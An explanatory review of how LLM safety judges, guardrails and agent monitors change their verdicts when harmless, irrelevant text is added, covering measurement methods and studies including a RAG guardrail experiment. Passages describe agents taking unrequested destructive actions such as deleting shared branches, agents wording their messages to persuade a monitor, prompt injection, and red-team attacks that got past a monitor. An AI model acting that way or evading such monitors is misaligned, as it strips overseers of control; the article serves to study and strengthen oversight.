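# Sensitivity of LLM safety judges to irrelevant but harmless context

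## What is a safety judge, and which additions ought not to change its verdict?

A safety judge is a language model that decides whether a text or an action is unsafe. Companies use safety judges to block harmful requests to chatbots, and researchers use them to score new models in safety tests. Developers also use them to supervise AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself with tools such as a command line or a web browser. There is far too much text for people to read, and ordinary programs can't do the job either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues point out in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) that safety questions have no single true answer that software could look up, so large-scale safety evaluation depends almost entirely on language models.

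Safety judges can wrongly change their verdict on an item when someone adds harmless text that has no bearing on the question. Such text is called irrelevant context, and the change of verdict is called a flip. Some additions do carry information that a good judge should use, and changing the verdict in response to them is not a fault.

### Guardrails, graders and monitors

A guardrail screens single requests or replies while a system is in use. An early example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the AI, the conversation, and the required output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The correct output is "safe" if the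 instruction is to assess the user, but "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning, if it is to assess the AI.

A grader labels model outputs to produce an evaluation score, not to block them. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded sessions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, that a safety pipeline had already flagged. It gave each session two scores from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of harm: 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a database that live services depend on, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in which a person had approved each step, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where an automatic check had replaced the person.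 Anthropic notes that the automatic check lets the agent work for longer stretches, so if the grader missed more harm in longer sessions, part of the gap would be due to grader error.

That automatic check is a monitor, a judge that reads an agent's transcript and looks for harmful actions. A transcript records the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issues) and the tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete every branch that matched a pattern. Anthropic designed the monitor to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

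Here the monitor's verdict replaces human approval. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 14, 2026. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic found that the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Other monitors review actions after they have been taken. *Classifier context rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, uses a prompt similar to the one in Anthropic's own offline monitoring. The monitor receives a whole dialogue and must begin its answer with "true" or "false".

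### From a score to a verdict

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Context windows have grown much larger, and so have the texts that safety judges read. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words. *Classifier context rot* reports that the transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens.

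A model computes a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. The decision threshold is the score above which the operator treats an item as unsafe. If the threshold is 0.5 and adding a harmless paragraph lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.48, the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. The same drop from 0.95 to 0.91 would not change the verdict.

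A judge can miss an unsafe item by marking it safe, or raise a false alarm by marking a harmless item unsafe. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe items that the judge catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging increases both. Anthropic's monitor handles this trade-off in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers with a single token. A slower stage then reasons in writing about whatever the filter flagged.

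| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and is fairly reliable. The middle column comes from only 52 actions. Such cases are rare because an agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must notice.

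### How surplus text reaches a judge

Test sets usually give a judge a single request or reply, but in ordinary use other text comes with it. A chatbot's guardrail may receive all the earlier turns of a long conversation, and if the system retrieves documents to support its answers, those can end up in the guardrail's input too.

Agents produce far more text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) describes coding agents that read long source files, execution logs and tool outputs before making a small edit, and research agents that collect noisy web pages before answering one factual question. A monitor that reads the full transcript has to process all of this, even though a dangerous command may take up a single line.

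An operator can shorten the transcript, as Anthropic does by giving its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's prose or tool results. When the engineers put those parts back, the monitor did worse on their set of dangerous actions. They suspect that a short transcript is easier for the monitor to process and gives the agent fewer chances to present its actions favourably. A version with only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because the evidence of what they wanted had been removed too. Even with the version the engineers chose, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up.

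### The invariance requirement

If an addition leaves the correct verdict unchanged, the judge's verdict should not change either. This requirement is called invariance. For example, a request for help with tax fraud remains one when a weather report follows it, so the report should not affect the verdict. Formally, for an item *x*, an addition *c*, the correct verdict *y* and the judge's verdict *f*, if *y*(*x* + *c*) = *y*(*x*), then *f*(*x* + *c*) should equal *f*(*x*).

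The idea is older than safety judges. Zhang and colleagues connect it with CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software that includes edits which should not change a prediction. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, an early test of the idea on arithmetic, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school problems. For example, they added the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. Of the problems that models of that time had solved without the extra sentence, no more than 18% were still solved whichever kind of sentence was added. Newer models are much steadier on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that these models' answers to individual questions still change.

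Taken literally, the requirement is too strict, because an addition can leave the correct verdict unchanged and still help a judge find it. Alloula and colleagues imagine a safety policy under which alcohol is unsafe, and a request that uses the invented word "alky" to get past keyword filters. The request breaks the policy whether or not the word is explained, but a judge that doesn't know the word may well mark the request safe, and a one-line definition should change that verdict. The requirement should therefore cover only additions that also carry no evidence about the correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues include this condition in their standard, which requires little change when the context contains no task-relevant evidence. With this condition added, the requirement applies even to a judge that was wrong to begin with. A judge that corrects its verdict after seeing an irrelevant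 weather report still fails the requirement, because the report gave it no evidence for the change.

The same added text can be evidence about one item and irrelevant to another, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it should affect the verdict. A stated purpose, for example, can change the right verdict. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers judges that process images as well as text, pairs a picture of a damaged lifting sling with two requests. The right action is to warn a user who wants to lift something with the sling, but to allow the request if the user wants it for a lesson with no load. The paper also includes changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the safety policy's rules.

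Consent works in a similar way for monitors, but is harder to interpret. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but mistook an earlier remark for permission. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. The monitor was right to consider the remark, but the remark did not cover that action. Because such errors come from misjudging relevant text, a test with irrelevant context will not find them.

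The requirement also excludes text written to deceive the judge. An agent might claim in its messages that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which is why Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the monitor. A web page might contain instructions meant to take over the agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. A judge should resist both, but such attacks are often tuned to the weak points of a particular system, and their presence may itself be evidence that something is wrong. Irrelevant context is a milder test because nobody wrote it to sway the verdict, so a failure on it is harder to excuse.

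### Judges that ignore what they should use

One might conclude that a judge should simply pay less attention to everything around the item. The experiments of Alloula and colleagues speak against this. They define the context-sensitivity of a judge as the share of items on which its verdict changes when context is added, with the safety policy held fixed:

Sens = (1/*N*) × the number of items *i* for which *f*(*xᵢ* + *cᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*)

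Here *N* is the number of items, and *cᵢ* is a short explanation of terms in request *xᵢ* that the judge probably does not know. The formula gives a flip rate, which counts changes for better and for worse, so the researchers also checked the verdicts against human labels. They tested 13 judges, the newest from March 2026, including three models trained specifically for safety work.

One data set has 194 English requests built around slang and events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests caught with the share of alarms that are justified.) One open model from OpenAI gained 0.09, while Alibaba's Qwen3 got slightly worse. On a second set, 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the explanations brought no consistent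 benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms. Judges kept their original verdict on more than 70% of these requests, and changed it more often when a request contained rare words.

The judges applied a new definition of a term when they had no existing standard for it, but they were much worse at following a new rule. The researchers wrote two new versions of the safety policy. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other classified even neutral information on any listed topic as unsafe. On the multilingual set, the new policies required changes to more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying the standards from their training.

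Two further experiments support that reading. Most judges easily applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced the labels "unsafe" and "safe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes. So the judges could follow the instructions as long as the task did not look like a safety task.

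Alloula and colleagues also shuffled the explanations, so that each request came with another request's explanation. This caused no notable drop in F1, and they conclude that the judges are robust to irrelevant context. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the additions were only a few sentences long and an average score can stay level while verdicts on single items change in both directions. Their ranking of the judges also gives a reason for caution, since those that changed their verdicts most often after a useful explanation also tended to do so after a useless one. Nvidia's safety model ranked first in all four comparisons. If the two kinds of sensitivity are linked, a judge trained to ignore surrounding context may also ignore the definition it needs.

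Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's monitor. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

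## How is a change of verdict measured?

To test whether an addition affects a judge, researchers show the judge each item twice, once without the addition and once with it, and compare the two verdicts. Because this paired design uses the same items in both conditions, a difference in verdicts can't arise from one set of items being harder than the other.

The pairing only works if everything except the addition stays the same. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added retrieved documents to the input of guardrails. Because such documents may also change the chatbot's reply, and with it the verdict the reply deserves, they generated each reply once and showed the guardrail that same reply with and without the documents. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put stock sentences before or after chatbot replies and used a program to check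 that all 2,700 altered texts still contained the original reply, byte for byte.

### Flip rates

The simplest measure is the flip rate over all items, the share for which the judge's verdicts *f*(*xᵢ* + *cᵢ*) and *f*(*xᵢ*) differ. It has the same formula as the context-sensitivity of Alloula and colleagues, but here the addition *cᵢ* is irrelevant text. She and colleagues made the flip rate their main measure, partly because nobody has to label the items first. Without labels, however, it cannot show whether the judge got better or worse. If the correct verdict *yᵢ* is known, the flips divide into two kinds:

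Negative flip: *f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* but *f*(*xᵢ* + *cᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ*

Positive flip: *f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ* but *f*(*xᵢ* + *cᵢ*) = *yᵢ*

When a judge can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", every flip is either negative or positive. The change in accuracy is then the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of items, *N*.

Zhou and colleagues use a different denominator. They count only the items that the judge got right without the addition:

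Flip rate among items first judged correctly = negative flips / items judged correctly without the addition

One measure is calculated separately for harmful and harmless replies. For harmful replies, it is the share of previously caught items that the judge misses once the context is added. It leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right, so it can be well above zero even when the added context helps the judge on balance. It also isn't comparable with flip rates over all items. If a judge catches half of all harmful items and the added context makes it miss a tenth of those, the measure is 10%, but the newly missed items are 5% of the harmful set.

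### An invented example

In this invented example, a judge classifies 500 harmful and 500 harmless items. It marks 450 of the harmful items unsafe and 440 of the harmless items safe, so it gets 890 out of 1,000 right. A researcher then adds a harmless document to every item and runs the judge again.

| Items marked unsafe | Without the document | Flip to safe | Flip to unsafe | With the document |
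|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of 500 harmful items | 450 (90%) | 40 | 5 | 415 (83%) |
| Of 500 harmless items | 60 (12%) | 38 | 3 | 25 (5%) |

The judge now gets 415 harmful and 475 harmless items right, which again adds up to 890. Accuracy stays at 89% even though 86 verdicts (8.6%) have flipped, because the 43 negative flips cancel the 43 positive ones. The negative flips are 40 harmful items that the judge now misses and 3 new false alarms. The positive flips are 5 harmful items that it now catches and 38 false alarms that it no longer raises.

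The judge has nevertheless become much more lenient. Unsafe recall has fallen from 90% to 83%, and the false positive rate has fallen from 12% to 5%. The number of missed unsafe cases has risen from 50 to 85, a 70% increase. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might welcome this change, but it would be a problem for one who relies on the judge to stop dangerous actions.

Among items first judged correctly, the flip rate is 40/450, or 8.9%, for harmful items and 3/440, or 0.7%, for harmless ones. Pooling the two gives 4.8%, which hides the difference. Accuracy is even less informative when harmful items are rare, as they usually are in ordinary use. If only 1% of the items were harmful and the error rates for each group were the same, the document would raise accuracy from 88% to about 95% while making the judge miss more harmful items.

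### The noise floor

A judge can also give different verdicts on identical inputs. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most probable token. The study by She and colleagues used temperature 0, and its formulas treat guardrails as deterministic.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same material at temperature 0. These judges rated the quality of chatbot answers, not their safety. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests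 in the batch cause tiny rounding differences, but did not test this. Lowering the temperature still helps. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), going from temperature 1 to 0 cut self-disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge's noise floor is the rate at which its verdicts differ between runs on identical input. If a judge marks an item unsafe with probability *p* on each run, two runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and peaks at one half when *p* is 0.5, so most of the noise comes from close cases. For Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, verdicts differed about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on the items where they varied at all.

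Zhou and colleagues define the floor differently, as the share of items on which three identical runs do not all agree. For a yes/no verdict, the expected value is 3*p*(1 − *p*), one and a half times the figure for two runs. They treat a flip rate as a real effect only if its whole confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) lies above this floor. This standard is somewhat stricter than necessary, because a flip rate compares only two runs. The floor was 1.5% or less for seven of their eight judges.

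It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the rest the effect of the addition. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, showed why this goes wrong. They studied language models that make medical decisions, and asked how often a decision changes when only the description of the patient's background does. The mathematics is the same for a safety judge. Let *p* be the probability of the verdict "unsafe" without the addition, and *q* the probability with it. With one run of each version, the chance of a flip is:

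*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½ [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two noise floors, and the second is the square of the effect, so small effects barely raise the flip rate. If an addition lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.7 to 0.6, the average noise floor is 45% and the expected flip rate is 46%. The shift of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence that a judge is robust.

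The problem is worse if researchers measure the floor only on the original items. Suppose an addition raises the probability of an "unsafe" verdict from 0.6 to 0.9. The expected flip rate between the original and the altered item is 42%, but the floor, measured between two runs on the original, is 48%. The addition has a large effect, yet the flip rate is below the floor because the addition also makes the judge more certain.

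Noise can also inflate the flip rate when it is measured only on items the judge first got right. Suppose a judge catches each harmful item in 90% of runs, and the added context has no effect. Of the items it catches on the first run, it will still miss about 10% on the second. These misses look like negative flips caused by the addition, but they arise because the researchers selected items the judge had just judged correctly.

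### Repeated scoring and majority vote

Researchers can reduce the noise by scoring each version several times and taking the majority verdict. If the judge marks a harmful item unsafe in 70% of single runs, a majority of three will do so 78% of the time. If an addition lowers the single-run figure to 40%, the majority figure falls to 35%. So voting does not hide a real shift, and in this case enlarges it from 30 points to 43. Zhou and colleagues rescored the altered replies three times for their most important results, to separate replies on which the judge's verdict varies from those the judge gets wrong every time.

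For Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, a majority vote over five runs removed only 39% of the noise floor (confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting can also improve the verdicts. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than an average single run, whereas turning off random sampling made the judges less accurate. But a vote among several runs is a different system from a judge that answers once, so if a guardrail in use gives one verdict per request, researchers should also measure its flip rate and noise floor with single runs at the same settings.

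### Testing the direction of the flips

Noise produces flips in both directions equally. The McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes/no data, makes use of this. It ignores all items on which the verdict stayed the same and asks whether the flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow. If the addition has no effect, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin. With *b* flips from unsafe to safe and *c* from safe to unsafe, the exact two-sided *p*-value is:

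*p*-value = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed over *k* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. If *b* and *c* are equal, the *p*-value is 1. In the invented example, 40 harmful items flip to safe and 5 to unsafe. 45 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 8 times in 100 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

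The result depends on which flips are compared. Over all 1,000 items, 78 verdicts move to safe and only 8 to unsafe, which is even stronger evidence of a shift. Comparing negative with positive flips instead gives 43 of each and a *p*-value of 1, because this tests for a change in accuracy, which is unchanged here. For safety judges, it makes sense to test the direction of the verdicts, separately for harmful and harmless items.

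Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the test is valid even with one run per version, provided that the items are independent, whereas estimating the effect on any single item takes repeated runs. The test's weakness is that opposite effects cancel. If an irrelevant addition reliably changes the verdict on 30 harmful items to safe and on 30 others to unsafe, the test detects no effect, even though 60 verdicts have changed.

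The exact test also often misses real effects when there are few flips. Five flips in the same direction give a *p*-value of 0.0625, so fewer than six flips can never reach the usual limit of 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the test's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect. The rate averaged only 2%, well below the 5% allowed. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of their scenarios, and it gives a *p*-value of 0.031 for the five flips.

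Testing many additions makes a false positive more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% limit, the chance of at least one is 37%. Zhou and colleagues tried nine stock texts on each judge, so they used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter limit for the smallest *p*-values to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

### A shift of all scores, or a loss of separation

If an addition makes a judge miss more harmful items, its scores for all items may have dropped together. The operator can then restore the old performance by lowering the decision threshold. Alternatively, the scores of harmful and harmless items may overlap more than before, and then no threshold will separate them as well as it used to.

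Six items with invented scores show the difference. The threshold is 0.5.

| | Harmful items | Harmless items | ROC-AUC | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the addition | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| All scores halved | 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Scores mixed up | 0.60, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

When the added context halves all the scores, the judge misses all three harmful items, but a new threshold of 0.25 corrects every error. When the context mixes up the scores, the judge misses two of them, and the same threshold catches all three only by also flagging two harmless items. Halving is therefore easier to correct, although it looks like the more serious fault from the verdicts alone.

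The larger invented example has the same ambiguity. Unsafe recall and the false positive rate both fell, as they would if all scores dropped. If the 40 newly missed items now score 0.48, a slightly lower threshold will recover them. If they score 0.05, recovering them will take a much lower threshold, which would also flag many harmless items. The verdicts are the same in both cases. However, eight verdicts flipped to unsafe, which a drop in every score can't cause, so those eight are due either to noise or to scores that rose. The result would be clearer if unsafe recall fell and the false positive rate rose. Changing the threshold moves both in the same direction, so that pattern would mean the judge had lost separation between unsafe and harmless items.

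To settle the question, researchers need scores. They can use the probability that the judge assigns to the word "unsafe", or ask the judge for a number. A common summary is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) gives it as the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless item in which the harmful item has the higher score:

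ROC-AUC = (1 / (*H* × *S*)) × the number of such pairs with score(harmful) > score(harmless)

*H* and *S* are the numbers of harmful and harmless items. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. In the mixed-up case above, the harmful item has the higher score in five of the nine pairs, so the value is 0.56.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains. It can therefore be used to detect when a judge gets worse at separating harmful from harmless texts, but not when the judge is failing at its current threshold. On texts unlike its training data, the Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (2026) reached a high ROC-AUC of 0.94 for self-harm, but gave the texts that were about self-harm an average probability of only 0.27. For crime,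 the average was 0.19 and the ROC-AUC only 0.72, so the order of the scores was worse too.

In practice, changing the input can leave the old threshold in the wrong place or make scores worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested harmfulness scores computed from the internal activity of language models. When the wording of requests changed but the meaning did not, verdicts at the old threshold deteriorated more than ROC-AUC did, so part of the damage came from where the threshold was set. When the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless requests in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, every type of score became worse at separating the two.

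For monitors, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, propose another measure, the suspicion gap. Their monitors gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the gap is:

Suspicion gap = mean score of malicious transcripts − mean score of benign transcripts

The transcripts come in pairs that differ only in the violation. The gap is the difference between the mean scores of the transcripts with the violation and those without it. A gap near zero, which the researchers found in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, means that the violation hardly changes the average score. Unlike ROC-AUC, the gap measures how far apart the scores are. In the table of six items, halving the scores halves the gap but leaves ROC-AUC at 1. When the scores are closer together, noise or a badly placed threshold is more likely to cause errors.

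Yang and colleagues prefer the gap because it is meant to expose "paranoia", their word for high suspicion of harmless transcripts, but it only does so if the scores of malicious transcripts don't rise by the same amount. If every score goes up by one point, the gap between the two means stays the same, and so does ROC-AUC, but false alarms increase. The most informative report would therefore give the two means separately, along with ROC-AUC and the error rates at the threshold in use. To test whether the shift is repairable, one can move the threshold until the false positive rate returns to its old level, then check whether unsafe recall has recovered too.

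### Small average changes that hide large individual ones

The most thorough measurement of individual changes comes from question answering. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published tests of eight language models on two multiple-choice question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two that require written answers, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. They used up to 500 questions from each set, 1,690 in total.

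The irrelevant context was designed to carry as little meaning as possible. Each of the ten contexts contained 10,000 tokens of text drawn from a pool of 10,000 random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, excluding common English words. One begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". Each context went before the question as a separate message. At temperature 1, every model answered each question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, and another model marked the answers.

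Let *sᵢ₀* be the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly without context, and *sᵢⱼ* the probability with context *j*. For *M* contexts, the average change for the question is:

Δ*ᵢ* = (1/*M*) Σ*ⱼ* *sᵢⱼ* − *sᵢ₀*

The mean of Δ*ᵢ* over all questions is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. The researchers' instability measure prevents this by ignoring the sign:

Instability = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* |Δ*ᵢ*|

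The other measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. Both measures use probabilities, so a shift of ten percentage points counts as ten points, whereas a flip rate reduces it to one. They may still understate the effect of any single context, because Δ*ᵢ* averages over ten contexts, and one that helps with a question can cancel out another that hurts.

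Both measures would be above zero even if the contexts did nothing, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability and the worst tail contains the estimates that chance made look worst. To correct for this, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which the "with context" answers also came from the answers without context, then subtracted the average result from the real one. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the worst-tail loss from 20.6 points to 10.0. As a check, they picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half, which gave a similar loss of 12.0 points.

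The corrected results for two of the question sets, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change | Instability | Worst-tail loss | SimpleQA: accuracy change | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
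| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but the worst-affected tenth of questions lost almost 20 points on average. Most questions were barely affected. The 10% that gained most and the 10% that lost most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The largest values were on GPQA, where Gemini's instability was 13.6 points and Mistral's worst-tail loss was 53.2. Gemini's accuracy there rose by 8.5 points, so high instability does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. Values on Humanity's Last Exam were mostly lower, partly because the models got at most 13% of its questions right, so their accuracy could not fall far.

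Individual cases look arbitrary. When asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool without the context and wrongly named Napoli with it. When asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with direct costs of $13 and overheads of $10, it wrongly answered $23 without the context and correctly answered $13 with it.

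The researchers added 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words to MMLU-Pro questions, and even ten had a measurable effect. Longer contexts generally hurt performance more, but not for every model. GPT-5.4's worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 and by 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens it was only 0.08, so testing only short contexts can miss questions that long ones would affect.

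Random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions with their answers made GPT-5.4 unstable, as pseudo-words did. They affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

The average correlation between the changes of two different models was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noisy measurement can hide a correlation, so the researchers checked how closely each model's changes matched between separate halves of its answers. They concluded that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have measured at least 0.22 on MMLU-Pro. Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions' answers would change. A model's own uncertainty predicted this modestly, but it did not predict whether the answer would get better or worse.

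The study tests question answering, not safety judging. Its measures are based on whether answers are right or wrong, so they don't distinguish misses from false alarms. The researchers also filtered out questions that might trigger safety rules, such as those on biosafety and cybersecurity. The effect sizes in the table therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for safety judges. They also come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering, and some reasoning reduced the effect. The effect also varied between stages of a model's training.

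Researchers can apply both measures to a safety judge by replacing the probability of a correct answer with the probability of a correct verdict, and computing the measures separately for harmful and harmless items. If the lack of correlation holds for safety judges too, a list of items that disrupt one judge's verdicts will do little to predict another's failures, but several different judges might correct each other's errors.

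Pseudo-words are less suitable for safety tests. Some attacks on language models look like gibberish, so a judge could reasonably treat 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words as a warning sign. Ordinary documents avoid this problem, though they may contain something relevant by chance.

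## Can one harmless document change a guardrail's verdict?

Ordinary documents can reach a guardrail through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question. The system adds these passages to the prompt along with the question, and a language model uses both to write its answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) explains that this gives the model up-to-date facts without retraining. A guardrail that screens the finished prompt, or checks the reply together with the prompt, also reads the passages.

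She et al. tested whether harmless passages change a guardrail's verdict. They published the study in October 2025 and a revised version with a second retriever in November 2026.

### The experiment

The study covers Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers turned into guardrails with a prompt. All five guardrails received the same instructions and the same list of 16 forbidden categories, which ranges from malware to tailored financial advice.

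The researchers drew harmful requests from seven public collections and had 6,795 after removing duplicates. Almost half came from one collection, AART, whose makers generated it with the help of AI. The researchers created the documents by splitting the English Wikipedia of May 2025 into 27.9 million passages of at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. Their main retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. In the standard setup, it supplied five passages.

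Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to forge a doctor's prescription. Without RAG, the guardrail receives only that question. RAG adds text before the question: an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and the documents, followed by five encyclopaedia passages about prescriptions and pharmacies. The request is just as unsafe, so the verdict should stay the same.

In the second task, the guardrails judged replies instead of requests. Eight language models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Google wrote 54,179 replies to the harmful requests, with the passages included in their prompts. Each guardrail judged every reply twice, once alongside the bare request and once alongside the request with its passages. In this task the passages are in the user's message, outside the reply being judged, whereas in the first task they are part of the message being judged.

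### How many verdicts flipped

| | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Texts judged by each guardrail | 6,795 | 54,179 |
| Flip rate, lowest to highest | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Mean flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Negative flips, as a share of all flips | 72% | 64% |

At a flip rate of 10.9%, the average guardrail changed its verdict on about 740 of the 6,795 requests. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on this task. The guardrails ranked differently on replies, so an operator who needs to screen both requests and replies can't infer one flip rate from the other. Neither a prompt telling the guardrails to ignore the passages nor longer reasoning reduced the flips much.

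She et al. treat every request in the harmful collections as truly unsafe, so a negative flip on these requests is always a change from "unsafe" to "safe". The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Combined with the mean flip rate, this implies that about 9.1% of verdicts flipped to "safe" and 1.8% to "unsafe", which would make 83% of flips negative. The published share of 72% is probably lower because it averages the five guardrails' shares, so a guardrail with few flips counts as much as Llama Guard 4.

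The passages lowered accuracy less on replies. If 64% of flips are negative and 36% positive, a flip rate of 8.4% lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points.

### Which documents and which replies

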